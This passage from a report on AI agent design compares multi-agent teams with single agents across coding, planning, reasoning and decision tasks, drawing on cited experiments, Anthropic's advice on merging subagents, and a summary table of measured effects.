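In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested whether fresh contexts helped a single agent. The agent first worked on three hard programs for 8 to 12 hours each, until its progress had slowed. They then continued from the same code, either by resuming the old session or by starting a new one with an empty conversation every three hours. The new sessions were ahead during the first hour in all six comparisons (three programs and two models) but finished clearly ahead in only one. In that case, the resumed session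 had spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed only the same tests.

A new team started from the same code improved the program sooner, but at equal cost it scored no higher than the chain of fresh single-agent sessions. Most of the benefit of a subagent's empty context is therefore available without a team.

The clearest remaining advantage for teams was on delta, a program that displays differences between files. The team scored higher at equal cost with both models tested. Instructing a single agent to divide the work in the same way reduced the team's lead after four hours by at most a quarter. Better file structure may explain some of the rest. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the team wrote 22 files, while the single agent wrote all 7,728 lines in one file. However, the experiment didn't vary file structure by itself.

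Dividing the code also caused failures. On a Solidity compiler, the main agent of one team added a check that rejected a common line ending. It then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs that couldn't reveal the mistake. On a Lua interpreter, the main agent gave nine libraries to nine subagents, but two needed access to a part of the core that no agent had been told to provide. This omission caused 69 of the 76 failures that only the team had.

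### Anthropic's advice to merge subagents

Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises companies to consider moving routers, planners and subject specialists into one main agent with skills. In comparisons across several companies' systems, Anthropic found that this design often gave better results than a team of subagents or one prompt containing everything, and was often cheaper and faster.

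One company used about a dozen specialist agents behind a single customer service, which made it hard to keep a consistent tone, and the handoffs added delay. Anthropic often sees companies give each department its own subagent, so that the system copies the organization chart instead of the structure of the task. It says that for many proposed designs, one clear prompt, four or five simple data tools and firm checks on the output would cover most of the work. A merged agent therefore still needs an output contract.

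The article gives no scores, sample sizes or budgets for these comparisons, and the cases come from companies that Anthropic advised, whose original designs may have been unusually poor. The advice is still somewhat credible because Anthropic would sell more tokens if companies used larger teams of agents.

Anthropic keeps subagents when a growing context measurably lowers quality, or when several jobs can run in parallel in contexts the system can discard afterward. It also keeps them when one agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions, and when it needs verification or separate permissions. For example, a subagent that reads outside documents may need to run without access to payments.

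### The case for keeping a team

Supporters of teams point first to tasks too large for one context. Anchan and Sen cite a system by Meyerson and colleagues that solved a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each step to fresh agents and voting on the result. They also cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which an expert-designed division of work raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5 on a task with a very large context. Six automatic team builders failed on that task, and on others they nearly always lost to a vote among samples from one model. The benefit came from dividing the work well rather than from having more agents.

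A team can also be faster than a single agent, and a developer may be willing to pay for that speed even if the final score doesn't change. Lyu and colleagues tested a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents on NL2Repo. After five minutes, the team passed 47.2% of the hidden tests, compared with 16.9% for the single agent. The team finished in 19 minutes on average, and the single agent in 27. The team gained no time on ProgramBench, because the program passes no tests until the main agent has joined the parts. Vals AI found that speed also depended on the model. GPT-6 Sol's teams ran in parallel and finished sooner, while Claude Opus 5.5's teams worked in successive waves and took longer.

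Parallel agents can also search different areas. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's findings were outside the code that the independent agents had searched, and within that code the two methods found about the same number per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, which is a reason to use both. The test didn't include a single agent working through everything, so it compares two ways of running many agents.

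A team may also be useful when its agents hold private information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent receives the same evidence, their messages can't add any. Messages can help only when agents hold different evidence, as when departments aren't allowed to share their records. Even then, agents often fail to use what the others know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, with the decisive facts split among them. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so splitting the facts makes sense only when no one agent is allowed to read them all.

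The remaining argument for dividing roles is independent review, which has the least direct support in these comparisons. Lu and colleagues found that a reviewer with a different backbone model can catch errors missed by the agent that wrote the work, but none of the frontier-model coding tests removed the reviewer from an otherwise identical team. Those tests also used a lead agent that combined routing, integration and some checking, with subagents below it.

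Nobody appears to have published a test of the full four-role design on a current frontier model, for either planning or coding. The closest evidence for planning comes from SERO's results with models from 2024 and 2025. The design may add little on NaturalPlan's trip-planning tasks, because Gemini-3-flash alone solves nearly all of them.

### Task properties and the measured effect of a team

| Kind of task | Property | Effect of a team compared with a single agent | Evidence |
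|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | few steps, each dependent on the last | 22 to 40 points lower | Kim and colleagues, nine models, 2025 |
| Planning | strict output format, current frontier model | unknown for the four-role design | no published test known |
| Research | parts that agents can study separately | 20 to 28 points higher, probably with more tokens | Kim and colleagues, financial questions |
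| Reasoning | several facts, clean text, equal cap of 1,000 thinking tokens | 3 to 5 points lower for most designs | Tran and Kiela, four models |
| Reasoning | 70% of the text masked or replaced | higher | Tran and Kiela, Qwen3-30B |
| Record keeping | 20 to 100 steps with a growing context | higher with fresh contexts | Anchan and Sen, one model |
| Decisions | facts split among agents that one agent could hold | lower | Anthropic, Claude models |
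| Coding | whole programs, random selection | 1 to 5 points higher at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, no gain at equal cost | Lyu and colleagues, three GPT models |
| Coding | hard programs with a working copy to compare against | 3 to 9 points higher on average, at 2.8 to 3.9 times the cost | Lyu and colleagues, three GPT models |
| Coding | complete web applications | 7.3 points higher in one of four settings, no significant difference in the others | Vals AI, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 |
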